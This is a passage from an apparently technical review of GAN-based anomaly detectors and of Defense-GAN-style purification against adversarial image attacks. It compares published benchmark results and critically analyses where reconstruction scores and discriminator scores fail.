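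The KDD99 test is also unusual because it treats attacks as the normal class and legitimate traffic as the anomaly. Researchers conventionally do this because most connections in the dataset are attacks. Zenati and colleagues flagged the 20% of test connections with the highest scores, but someone using a detector in practice would not know the share of anomalies in advance. The gain in speed is much clearer. EGBAD processed a batch of MNIST digits in 8 milliseconds, while AnoGAN took 6.7 seconds.

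In practice a BiGAN's encoder is imperfect, and G(E(x)) can be a realistic image of something other than x, which would give a normal input a high score. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* with ALAD, which adds two more discriminators. One of them, D_xx, learns to distinguish the pair (x, x) from the pair (x, G(E(x))). The encoder and generator are trained to make the two pairs indistinguishable, which they can do only by making the reconstruction match the input. The other discriminator does the same for latent codes.

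ALAD then takes its score from an inner layer f_xx of D_xx:

A(x) = ‖f_xx(x, x) − f_xx(x, G(E(x)))‖₁

Pixel distance is a noisy measure of resemblance. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values, although the photograph looks the same.

The image tests were harder than the usual MNIST ones. Each treated a single class of SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or CIFAR-10 as normal and the other nine as abnormal. ALAD's average AUROC was 0.575 on SVHN, against 0.541 for AnoGAN, and 0.607 on CIFAR-10, against 0.595. ALAD was also about 1,000 times faster than AnoGAN. These scores are not far above chance, and on CIFAR-10 the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between tasks. ALAD's features did no better than plain pixel distance on SVHN and only marginally better on CIFAR-10.

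ALAD did badly when the digit 3 was the normal class. It reconstructed 2s and 5s fairly well, probably because they look similar to 3s, and so gave them low anomaly scores. It also reconstructed trucks and ships fairly well after training on cars. *Spot The Odd One Out* (2023) identifies a gap in ALAD's training that helps explain these results. The training encourages good reconstruction of normal data but does nothing to ensure poor reconstruction of anomalies. The same is true of AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and EGBAD. All these methods rely on the generator being unable to produce abnormal inputs, but none of their losses enforces this.

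### Comparing codes instead of images

Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, moved the comparison into latent space. Their generator is an autoencoder. An encoder G_E compresses the input x into a code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction G(x). A separate encoder E then compresses the reconstruction into a second code. The score is the distance between the two codes:

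A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(G(x))‖₁

Suppose x is a scan of a bag with a gun in it. G_E may record the gun in the first code, but a decoder trained on harmless bags can't reproduce it, so the gun is missing from the reconstruction. The second code therefore doesn't record the gun and differs from the first. Training minimises three losses on normal images: the difference in discriminator features, the pixel difference and the distance between the codes. Akcay and colleagues gave the pixel difference 50 times the weight of each other loss because this worked best in their tests.

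They compared the method with AnoGAN and EGBAD on a UK government collection of X-ray scans, which contains 4,680 images of concealed firearms and 67,672 of harmless baggage and parcels.

| Detector | Source of the reconstruction | What the score compares | AUROC | Run time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | gradient search | pixels and discriminator features | 0.703 | 7,223 |
| EGBAD | encoder trained with the GAN | pixels and discriminator response | 0.712 | 8.87 |
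| GANomaly | autoencoder | latent codes | 0.882 | 2.53 |

On a second set, made of small patches cut from baggage scans, GANomaly scored highest on guns and gun parts but got 0.520 on knives, below AnoGAN's 0.599. Akcay and colleagues attribute this to the simple shape of a knife.

On MNIST, a GANomaly model trained without 2s still reconstructed them well, so pixel error would have missed them, but the distance between the codes was enough to separate them from the other digits. Di Mattia and colleagues nevertheless count such disagreement between the two measures as a drawback. When the latent score is high for an image that the model reproduces almost perfectly, the detector flags the image, but comparing pixels doesn't reveal why. The latent score can also be low for an image that the model reproduces badly.

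GANomaly also differs from the kind of projection described earlier because its decoder never receives random codes. The network therefore has no fixed distribution of latent codes that represents normal data. The encoder passes its code for an abnormal input directly to the decoder, and there is no equivalent of a search that penalises unlikely codes.

### Why the discriminator's output is a poor score

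Detectors can be built around reconstructions rather than the GAN's discriminator because the discriminator learns to separate real data only from the output of one particular generator. If that generator's digits have slightly blurred edges, the discriminator can lower its loss by checking whether edges are sharp. A crisp photograph of a shoe would pass this check and get a high score for realism.

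Improving the generator doesn't help the discriminator flag unfamiliar inputs. As generated samples become more like real data, the discriminator has fewer differences to learn from, and at the optimum it outputs ½ for all real data.

Zenati and colleagues make this argument about D_xx and tested it. Scoring with the output of D_xx instead of its inner features lowered the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.504 on SVHN and from 0.607 to 0.540 on CIFAR-10. The inner features avoid part of the problem because the detector uses them only to compare two images. These features can differ when an input and its reconstruction differ in shape or texture, even if the final layer would classify both as real.

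A discriminator might still be a good detector if it were trained against fakes that closely surround the normal data on all sides, because separating those fakes from real images would require learning where the normal data end. An ordinary generator is instead trained to put its samples where the real data are.

### Generating samples at the boundary

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee and colleagues (2017) also trained a generator to produce samples of this kind, but they used the samples to train the classifier. Their detector simply flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. Ordinary classifiers are badly suited to this because they can assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that MNIST classifiers, when given random noise, often assign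 a probability of 91% to some digit.

Their confidence loss has two parts. The usual part trains the classifier to label normal images correctly. The new part trains it to give every class the same probability on abnormal images:

E_in[−log P(y | x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(· | x))]

Here U is the uniform distribution over the classes, β weights the new term, and E_in and E_out are averages over normal and abnormal images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform. With ten classes, it is zero if each class has a probability of 0.1, and about 1.85 if one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

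Choosing the abnormal images is difficult because no collection can cover everything. Lee and colleagues used two clusters of normal points in a large square to illustrate that abnormal points near the normal data are more useful for training. When they scattered 100 abnormal points over the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident in areas around the clusters. It was confident only at the clusters when they drew the 100 points from a smaller square around them.

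The choice of abnormal training examples also mattered for real images. A classifier trained with SVHN as normal and CIFAR-10 as abnormal detected practically all images from other datasets. With the roles reversed, the classifier detected 99.8% of SVHN images, but its detection of scene photographs from LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. The house numbers in SVHN are apparently too narrow a sample of the images outside CIFAR-10.

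The generator is meant to supply better abnormal images. It minimises the usual GAN loss plus the same KL term, now measured on its own samples:

β · E[KL(U ‖ P(· | G(z)))] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The KL term moves the generated samples away from the middle of any class, to regions where the classifier has low confidence. The GAN loss keeps them from becoming noise, which the discriminator would easily classify as fake. Together, the two terms favour samples at the edge of the normal data. In the two-cluster example, an ordinary GAN generated points throughout the clusters, whereas the GAN with the KL term generated points around their borders.

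Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier. Both lower the KL term, the generator by producing images that the classifier labels with low confidence, and the classifier by lowering its confidence on the images it receives. Neither the generator nor the discriminator is needed after training, so detection takes no more computation than ordinary classification.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, joint training raised the share of LSUN images detected from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for an SVHN classifier, without reducing classification accuracy. The CIFAR-10 improvement is large, but the classifier still missed most of the LSUN images. Lee and colleagues emphasise that their method trains only on normal data, but they tuned β, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each abnormal dataset, so the method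 had some help from the kinds of image it was later tested on.

### Choosing a discriminator with real outliers

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, made the use of real outliers an explicit part of the method. In its basic form, OpenGAN is an ordinary GAN that trains on normal data and uses the output of D as its score. It saves many versions of D during training and chooses which to keep using a small validation set of normal and abnormal examples. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error works. How well a version separated real from generated data did not correlate with how well it separated normal from abnormal data, as one would expect if D learns about its generator and not about abnormality in general. Some versions from the middle of training were nevertheless very good detectors, perhaps because the generator's samples were then still spread around the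 normal data.

The second change is to generate features instead of images. Kong and Ramanan pass each image through the existing classifier and keep the 512 numbers that enter its last layer. The generator learns to imitate these feature vectors, and the discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the real ones. Generating features is far easier than generating pixels, and the method adds only a small network to a classifier already in use.

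One set of tests treated some classes of a dataset as normal and the rest as abnormal. The feature version reached an AUROC of 0.988 on SVHN and 0.973 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.881 and 0.971 for the pixel version and 0.886 and 0.757 for the classifier's highest class probability. Kong and Ramanan also applied their selection method to a pixel-based BiGAN. Its discriminator's output scored higher than its reconstruction error, with 0.880 against 0.822 on SVHN and 0.968 against 0.924 on CIFAR-10. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Kong and Ramanan appear to have selected the discriminators on the same validation data they used to report the results.

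Another test is more convincing because it includes outliers that were not used to select D. TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, served as the normal data. D was selected using one outside dataset, then tested on that dataset and three others. The feature version averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.934, so the outliers used for selection did not have to resemble those in the test. The pixel version was less dependable. When selected using CIFAR-10 images, it scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.550 on MNIST digits.

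The full OpenGAN trains D on real outliers as well as generated ones. This did not change the average score on TinyImageNet, but it made a large difference on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes where the task was to find pixels belonging to objects outside the 19 known classes, such as pushchairs. The basic version scored 0.709 on Cityscapes, slightly worse than the 0.721 from the classifier's highest class probability. Training on real outliers raised the score to 0.885. However, a plain classifier trained on the same outliers without a GAN reached 0.861, so most of the improvement came from the real outliers rather than the generated ones.

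## How reliable are GAN-based detectors?

Most published results for GAN detectors come from their inventors, who choose the datasets, the settings and the methods to compare against. Researchers with no stake in these detectors have reported weaker results. In their tests, AnoGAN located factory defects less accurately than a plain autoencoder, and GANomaly did little better than guessing on street scenes.

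### Industrial defects

MVTec AD is a widely used test of how well detectors find manufacturing defects. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022), it has 3,629 training images and 1,725 test images in 15 categories. Ten categories are objects, such as screws, and five are textures, such as carpet. The training images contain no defects, and each detector trains on one category at a time.

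Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, compared nine detectors on these images. They work for MVTec, the company the dataset is named after, and one of the detectors was their own, but they did not invent AnoGAN. They measured the share of each defect that a detector marks, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly marks up to 30% of normal pixels. A perfect detector would score 1 and random marking 0.15. The table shows six of the nine detectors.

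| Detector | All categories | Textures | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher (Bergmann and colleagues' own) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbour on pretrained features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| AnoGAN | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| K-means on pretrained features | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

AnoGAN came eighth, but its true rank may be lower. K-means has identical scores for carpets and zips to three decimal places, as do two other methods. This looks like a copying error, and if the correct k-means score for zips is higher, AnoGAN could come last.

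AnoGAN did worst on textures, scoring 0.18 on tiles and 0.20 on carpets. A likely reason is that a generator can learn to make convincing images of carpet without being able to reproduce the exact arrangement of fibres in a particular photograph. The reconstruction error is then high everywhere, so a cut in the carpet hardly stands out.

The student–teacher method avoids this problem by comparing features instead of pixels. Its teacher is a network already trained to describe small patches of ordinary photographs. Several student networks learn to reproduce the teacher's output on defect-free images, and the detector marks places where their outputs differ from the teacher's or from one another. The teacher was trained on a large collection of photographs, whereas AnoGAN learns each category from about 240 images. However, pretrained features do not guarantee success, as the k-means result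 shows.

Later figures in *Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) show a wider gap in AUROC for deciding whether a whole image contains a defect. On four of the textures, AnoGAN scores between 0.49 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. PatchCore, which compares each patch's pretrained features with a stored collection from normal images, scores between 0.98 and 1.00.

### Brain scans

AnoGAN was designed for medical images, but there is too little evidence from brain imaging to tell whether GANs do better on such images. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies that appeared between January 2018 and December 2025. Only four used GANs, while eleven used diffusion models, nine used autoencoders and nine used variational autoencoders.

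Only one of the GAN studies reported an AUROC, which was 0.749 for telling damaged from healthy voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) in CT scans of head injuries. Voxel-level AUROCs across the review ranged from about 0.58 to 0.97. The GAN's score is in the middle of that range, but it can't be used to rank GANs against other models because no other study in the AUROC comparison used head-injury scans. Mahé and colleagues warn against ranking the model families at all, because the studies differ in patients, scanners, thresholds and units of measurement.

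Some of the reported scores are also likely to be too high. Ten of the 33 studies chose their threshold after training to maximise the score, which a hospital could not do with new patients. Three of the four GAN studies took their healthy training scans from the same dataset as their test scans, so their results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work with another hospital's scanner. None of the four released its code.

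A high AUROC can be misleading when lesions are small, because healthy voxels far outnumber damaged ones and make up most of those flagged. One variational autoencoder in the review had an AUROC of 0.898 on stroke scans, but its average precision, which reflects the share of flagged voxels that are damaged, was only 0.186.

Recent comparisons largely omit GANs. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (2026) tested detectors on scans of patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumour, and included three established diffusion detectors but no GAN. All three located tumours less accurately than both a denoising autoencoder, which cleans the image in a single step, and a method trained on synthetic anomalies.

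Comparing an image with its reconstruction can still be a good way to locate brain lesions. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a broad benchmark in which reconstruction-based methods beat the alternatives at finding abnormal voxels in brain MRI. The benchmark included tumours but no dataset of smaller lesions, which are harder to find.

### Street scenes and synthetic images

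In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested whether GANomaly could warn a self-driving car about unfamiliar surroundings. They first nearly matched its published results on MNIST. They then trained it on 6,239 photographs from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of real driving scenes, leaving out every scene labelled as containing a rider, train, motorcycle or bicycle. The test set had 902 scenes without these objects and 957 with at least one of them.

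One version of GANomaly's score flagged 509 of the 957 abnormal scenes, but also 442 of the 902 normal ones. The other version flagged only three abnormal scenes. GANomaly's training data contained no motorcycles, yet the model reconstructed one as well as the rest of the street, so there was no difference to detect.

The test was harsh and partly unfair, because the unusual object in some "abnormal" scenes was tiny or not visible at all, and some trains looked much like buildings. Habib and colleagues also report an accuracy of 96.3%, but they rescaled the scores of normal and abnormal scenes separately to get it. This requires knowing in advance which scenes are abnormal, so the figure does not measure detection.

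A GAN did better in a much simpler setting. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) tested one on synthetic 40×40-pixel images of either a bright spot on a noisy background or the background alone. The unfamiliar images had a different kind of noise added or pictures from another dataset overlaid. The GAN's discriminator was about as sensitive to these changes as a Bayesian neural network, which estimates how uncertain it is about its own predictions. The discriminator's output can therefore be useful when normal images vary little and abnormal ones differ from them obviously, but neither condition holds on a busy street.

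### Two ways a reconstruction score goes wrong

The error that a detector reports for an image x has two parts:

reported error = d(x)² + s(x)

Here d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest image the generator can make, and s(x) is the extra error because the search did not find that image. Neither directly measures whether x is abnormal.

A rare but normal input can raise either part of the anomaly score, because the generator may not have learned to produce inputs like it or the search may have got stuck. The resulting false alarms mainly affect unusual members of the normal class, such as healthy patients with uncommon anatomy.

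An abnormal but simple input can score low because it has little detail for the generator to get wrong. Suppose a generator trained on digits can draw a thin 1 with 40 white pixels. An all-black image contains no digit, but its squared distance from that 1 is only 40. A thick, unusual 8 with 200 white pixels has the same error if its closest match misses a fifth of them, so the detector can't tell this genuine digit from the blank image. A small abnormality in a large image can also score low because it adds little to a sum over all pixels.

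Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed defects, since a generator flexible enough to match unusual normal inputs may also reproduce defects. Diffusion models face the same trade-off. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for testing detectors on brain MRI, notes that these models tend either to copy the anomaly or to invent healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own.

Bauer and Müller trace the problem to training that never penalises an autoencoder for reproducing a defect. They argue that narrowing the autoencoder's code does not help, because the training goal stays the same. They artificially damaged normal images and trained an autoencoder to restore the originals. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on MVTec AD, so a reconstruction score can work very well when the autoencoder is trained to remove damage. But the artificial damage has to resemble real defects, and the method isn't meant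 for errors such as a wrong number of parts, where each part looks normal.

### Would a probability be a better score?

Some generative models, unlike GANs, can compute a probability density for any image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) describes why flagging images with a low density often fails to detect unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick and co-authors found that a model trained on one dataset can give images from a different dataset a higher density than images of the kind it was trained on.

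One explanation is that the densest region of a high-dimensional distribution contains almost none of its samples. A normalising flow, for example, is a model that converts each image into a code of the same length and back again. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its code does too, and the model is trained to make these codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution. That distribution is densest where every number in the code is zero. Yet nearly all codes drawn from it have a length close to √3072, or about 55, because the squared length is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1. The logarithm of the density is about 1,536 lower at that length than at zero. The model can therefore assign a higher density to an unfamiliar image whose code falls near zero than to almost any normal image.

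This failure does not directly apply to GAN detectors, because they measure distance instead of density. A flow can assign high density to an image it would almost never generate, but a GAN detector's error is small only if the generator can produce something close to the input.

However, a generator can produce some images that it is very unlikely to produce by chance. In a GAN whose codes contain 100 numbers, random codes have a length of about 10, so sampling almost never gives a code near zero, but a search can end there. The input then gets a low score even though the generator would almost never produce the matching image from a random code.

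Checking the length of the code would catch this case, but Osada and colleagues point out that length alone loses too much information. A code with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has exactly the expected length, although a standard Gaussian practically never produces a 10. Their detector uses the small numerical errors from converting an image to a code and back with a flow. They report average AUROCs above 0.95 on ImageNet photographs and say it also detects adversarial examples.

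### Can reconstruction error reveal an attack?

An adversarial example is harder to detect than a scratched tile because the attacker keeps the change small. Samangouei and colleagues proposed treating an image as attacked if its Defense-GAN reconstruction error, ‖G(z*) − x‖², exceeds a threshold θ. They computed this error for every test image in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, and for copies altered by FGSM using gradients from a substitute model.

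The alarm worked best when the search used many gradient steps L and many restarts R. Restarts mattered a lot, probably because they keep a search that gets stuck on a clean image from causing a false alarm. Weaker attacks were harder to catch, and when the perturbation budget ε was very small, the alarm missed many attacks unless it also raised many false alarms.

A rough calculation shows why. FGSM can add about ε² per pixel to the squared error, which is 0.09 for ε = 0.3 but only 0.01 for ε = 0.1. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) later reported an average error of about 0.013 per pixel in Defense-GAN's reconstructions of attacked digits, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack it used looks for small perturbations. If both papers used pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 0.1 adds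 no more error than the generator's ordinary inaccuracy does.

The FGSM attack was also not designed to keep the reconstruction error low. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) show how an attacker could keep it low. Their Invert and Classify procedure searches for z* and rejects the input as "unnatural" if ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at least η; otherwise, it classifies G(z*). They present this procedure as an ineffective first attempt at a defence.

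An attacker can evade the detector by searching the latent space for a code that makes the generator produce an image the classifier gets wrong. Because the image is an output of the generator, its distance from the generator's range is zero, and no threshold η can exclude it as long as the defender's search works properly. If the search works badly, η has to be larger so that normal images still pass, but a larger η also accepts adversarial images that are farther from the range.

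### Using the predicted class

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GAN scores miss adversarial examples because a small perturbation barely affects the reconstruction error and often leaves the discriminator's output unchanged. Their detector therefore also uses the classifier's label for the image. If an attacker alters a 6 so that the classifier reads it as a 7, the altered image is still a convincing digit but not a convincing 7.

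The detector uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator takes a class c as well as a latent code, and its discriminator estimates both the probability D(x) that an image is real and the probability p_D(c | x) that it belongs to class c. For an image x that the classifier labels ĉ, Wang and colleagues compute two main scores:

generator score: min over z of ‖x − G(z | ĉ)‖²

discriminator score: log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ | x)

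A high generator score or a low discriminator score suggests an attack. In the example, the generator has to reproduce the altered 6 using only images of 7s, which should leave a large error.

They tested these scores on images altered by FGSM and by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The table gives results for the version of Carlini–Wagner that continues until the classifier is over 90% confident in the wrong label. The measure is the part of the AUROC from false-alarm rates below 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

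| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, which ignores the label | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| AC-GAN, generator score | 0.153 | 0.018 | not tested |
| AC-GAN, discriminator score | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| ADA, which models the classifier's inner layers without a GAN | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.131 |

The label made reconstruction error much more useful on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the generator score was no better than guessing, because the generator reconstructed even clean photographs badly. The generator score also took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator score.

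The discriminator score did best in all three columns. This is consistent with evidence that an ordinary discriminator's output is a poor score, because an AC-GAN's discriminator is also a second classifier. An attack aimed at one classifier may not change the other's prediction, so a disagreement between them can reveal the attack. Much of the improvement probably comes from the second classifier, but Wang and colleagues do not report results for the two terms of the score separately.

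The second classifier can also provide a replacement label for images the detector has flagged. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, this label was right for 83% of the detected images, compared with 21% when Defense-GAN reconstructed the image and the original classifier labelled the reconstruction. On MNIST, Defense-GAN was slightly better, at 92% compared with 90%.

Detectors often fail once the attacker knows about them. In a 2017 review, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Wang and colleagues cite the review's finding that some detectors that work on MNIST are quite ineffective on CIFAR-10.

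Wang and colleagues tested their discriminator score against an attacker who knows everything about it. They searched for perturbations to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They set the detector's threshold to reject 14% of clean images, a false-alarm rate too high for many applications. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack got every image past both, though it needed larger perturbations and more steps than an attack on the classifier alone. The printed formula for the attack appears to have a sign error, since it would lower the discriminator's outputs and so make detection easier. This is probably only a misprint, because the attack succeeded.

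## How does projection onto the generator's range remove a perturbation?

Projection gives the classifier the generator's closest match to an attacked image, with the aim of recovering the image's label. Detecting the attack alone does not provide that label. Purification means using a generative model to clean an input before classification, and *MANI-Pure* (2025) lists Defense-GAN among the early examples.

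Projection removes the part of a perturbation that points away from the generator's range and keeps the part that runs along it. How much it helps therefore depends on the direction the attacker chooses.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has only two numbers, and the generator can produce only the points on the line through the origin in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The direction v = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to that line, and both vectors have length 1. The clean input is 5u, or (3, 4). A classifier computes the score

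s(x) = u·x + 3v·x

and answers B if the score exceeds 6, and A otherwise. The clean input scores 5, so the answer is A, which is correct.

An attacker adds 0.5v, which moves the input to (3.4, 3.7). The score rises to 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, and the classifier outputs B. Projecting the input onto the line removes the 0.5v and recovers (3, 4), so the classifier outputs A again. The squared reconstruction error is 0.5² = 0.25.

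Now suppose the attacker adds 1.1u instead. The input becomes 6.1u, its score is 6.1, and the classifier again answers B. This time the input is already on the line, so projection leaves it where it is and the error is 0. Neither the projection nor a detector based on reconstruction error notices anything. (If a person would also call 6.1u a B, the classifier is right and there has been no attack. The example assumes that the true label is still A.)

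Projection makes the attacker's task harder. Without it, the smallest successful change is 1/√10, or about 0.32, in the direction u + 3v, which has length √10. With projection, only movement along u has an effect, so the smallest successful change is 1.

Training does nothing to prevent the classifier from putting a large weight on v. Every training input lies on the line, where v·x is zero, so any weight on v fits the data equally well. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that something similar happens in small neural networks. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace, gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only within that subspace. The perpendicular parts of the weights keep their random starting values, so the network stays sensitive to perpendicular changes in the input.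 A small change of this kind can flip the label, and the same perturbation works on many inputs.

Real images only roughly fit this description. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and 153 account for 95%. They also show that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network less sensitive to perpendicular changes. In their setting, a defender could therefore get some of the benefit of projection by training the classifier differently.

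### Random noise is easier to remove than an attack

Suppose the generator's range is a flat k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional image space, and every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise of the same strength. This noise is equally strong on average in every direction, so each coordinate axis carries on average 1/n of its squared length, even if the axes are rotated. If k of the axes lie in the subspace, projection keeps the noise along those k and removes the rest. That leaves on average k/n of the squared length, or about √(k/n) of the length. For an image of 784 pixels and a code of 128 numbers, the remaining noise has about √(128/784), or 0.40, of its original length.

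In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) extend the result to generators, whose ranges are not flat. They assume a ReLU generator with random weights and widening layers, much as Hand and Voroninski did. Before each step, their search compares the current code z with −z and continues from the better one, so it can escape the false minimum that Hand and Voroninski's theorem does not rule out. They prove that the search reduces the squared length of the noise to about k/n of its original value, up to factors that depend on the number and width of the layers.

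The proof doesn't cover trained generators, so Heckel and colleagues also tested two networks trained on MNIST, with codes of 10 and 20 numbers. The error grew in proportion to the variance of the noise, as the theory predicts, and grew about half as fast with the shorter code. But without noise, the longer code gave the lower error because it could represent the digits better. A defender who uses a shorter code therefore removes more noise but also loses more of the image.

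An attacker's perturbation need not shrink like this, because it is not random. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the difference with a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 92% of clean images right. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, random changes reduced accuracy to 87%, FGSM to 15%, and an iterated version of FGSM to zero. For linear classifiers with n-dimensional inputs, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. In a numerical example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the ratio at 15 or more.

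*Robustness of classifiers* also considers an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, and finds that the perturbation must then be about √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted one. Someone attacking a classifier behind a projection is in a similar position. With 784 pixels and a 128-dimensional range, they need a perturbation about 2.5 times as long. A subspace with only 1% of the dimensions would raise the factor to 10, but the paper notes that people might still not see such a change in a complex image.

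In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a face classifier's loss gradient runs along the range of a GAN, and found that the share was only slightly higher than for a random vector. If an attack follows this gradient and ignores the defence, projection will therefore remove most of the perturbation's length. The same may be true for other classifiers.

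Such an attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose the classifier is linear and √(k/n) of its gradient's length lies along the range. A perturbation in the direction of the gradient keeps √(k/n) of its length after projection, but only k/n of its effect on the score, because the classifier is also less sensitive in the directions that remain. To change the score as much as it would without projection, the perturbation must be n/k times as long, or about 6 times in the MNIST example. If the attacker moves only along the range, it must be only √(n/k) times as long, or about 2.5 times. In the two-dimensional example, the factors are 10 and about 3.2.

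A curved range gives even weaker protection. Heckel and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem, which allows any kind of noise, doesn't guarantee that projection reduces the noise at all. Projection can even increase the error. If the clean image x is in the range and the attacker adds δ, the nearest point in the range is at most ‖δ‖ from the attacked image, but it can be up to 2‖δ‖ from x. For example, if the range is shaped like a horseshoe and the attacker pushes an input from one arm just past the midpoint between the two, projection can move it the rest of the way to the other arm.

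### The Defense-GAN algorithm

Samangouei and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's training images, without the labels. For each new image x, the program runs the search described earlier, taking L gradient steps from each of R random codes, and passes the best match, G(z*), to the classifier instead of x. The method requires no knowledge of the attack and no change to the classifier, although a developer can also train the classifier on reconstructed images.

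The defence is useful only if it leaves clean images recognisable. Samangouei and colleagues rely on the earlier convergence result that, as p_g approaches p_data, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero. In the limit, the generator can reproduce a clean image almost exactly, so the classifier should give the reconstruction the same label as the original.

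In practice, the GAN has not converged and the search may miss the best code. Even if G(z*) is close to x, the classifier may label it differently. The classifier needs a defence because small changes can alter its output, and replacing x with G(z*) is also a small change. Results on clean Fashion-MNIST images suggest that this replacement affects accuracy. With 200 search steps, a classifier trained on the original images labelled 83.7% of the reconstructions correctly, compared with 91.5% for one trained on reconstructions. On MNIST, the figures were 97.1% and 98.6%.

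Samangouei and colleagues hypothesise that projection will reduce adversarial noise, because such noise follows a different distribution from the GAN's training images. They do not give a comparable argument that projection removes an attack.

### What the original tests found

The 2018 tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and photographs from CelebA, which the classifier had to label as male or female. One baseline, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), cleans images with an autoencoder. The other was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, here made with FGSM. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's classifier A under white-box attacks. FGSM had a budget of ε = 0.3.

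| Dataset | Attack | No attack or defence | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.988 | 0.191 | 0.651 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.997 | 0.141 | 0.989 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 0.934 | 0.102 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.797 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.934 | 0.076 | 0.896 | 0.060 | 0.157 |
| CelebA | FGSM | 0.965 | 0.087 | 0.926 | 0.099 | 0.123 |
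| CelebA | Carlini–Wagner | 0.965 | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.099 | 0.569 |

The third attack, RAND+FGSM, takes a small random step before the FGSM step. Defense-GAN did about as well against it as against plain FGSM. On MNIST, the defence therefore seemed to recover almost all the accuracy lost to the attacks.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later attacks designed around the defence reduced accuracy far more. But the original results already implied that the white-box attacks had missed perturbations that would have worked. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A with Defense-GAN scored 87.9% against the white-box FGSM attack, but only 58.6% or 47.9% against black-box FGSM attacks with the same perturbation budget, depending on the substitute model the attacker trained. On MNIST, it scored 98.8% against the white-box attack and 93.1% or 91.4% against the black-box ones. An attacker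 who knows everything about a defence can also train a substitute, so a good white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a black-box one.

Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low black-box scores on Fashion-MNIST to the large perturbation budget, which makes some of the clothes hard for people to recognise. This can't explain why the scores were lower than in the white-box test, because both tests used the same budget.

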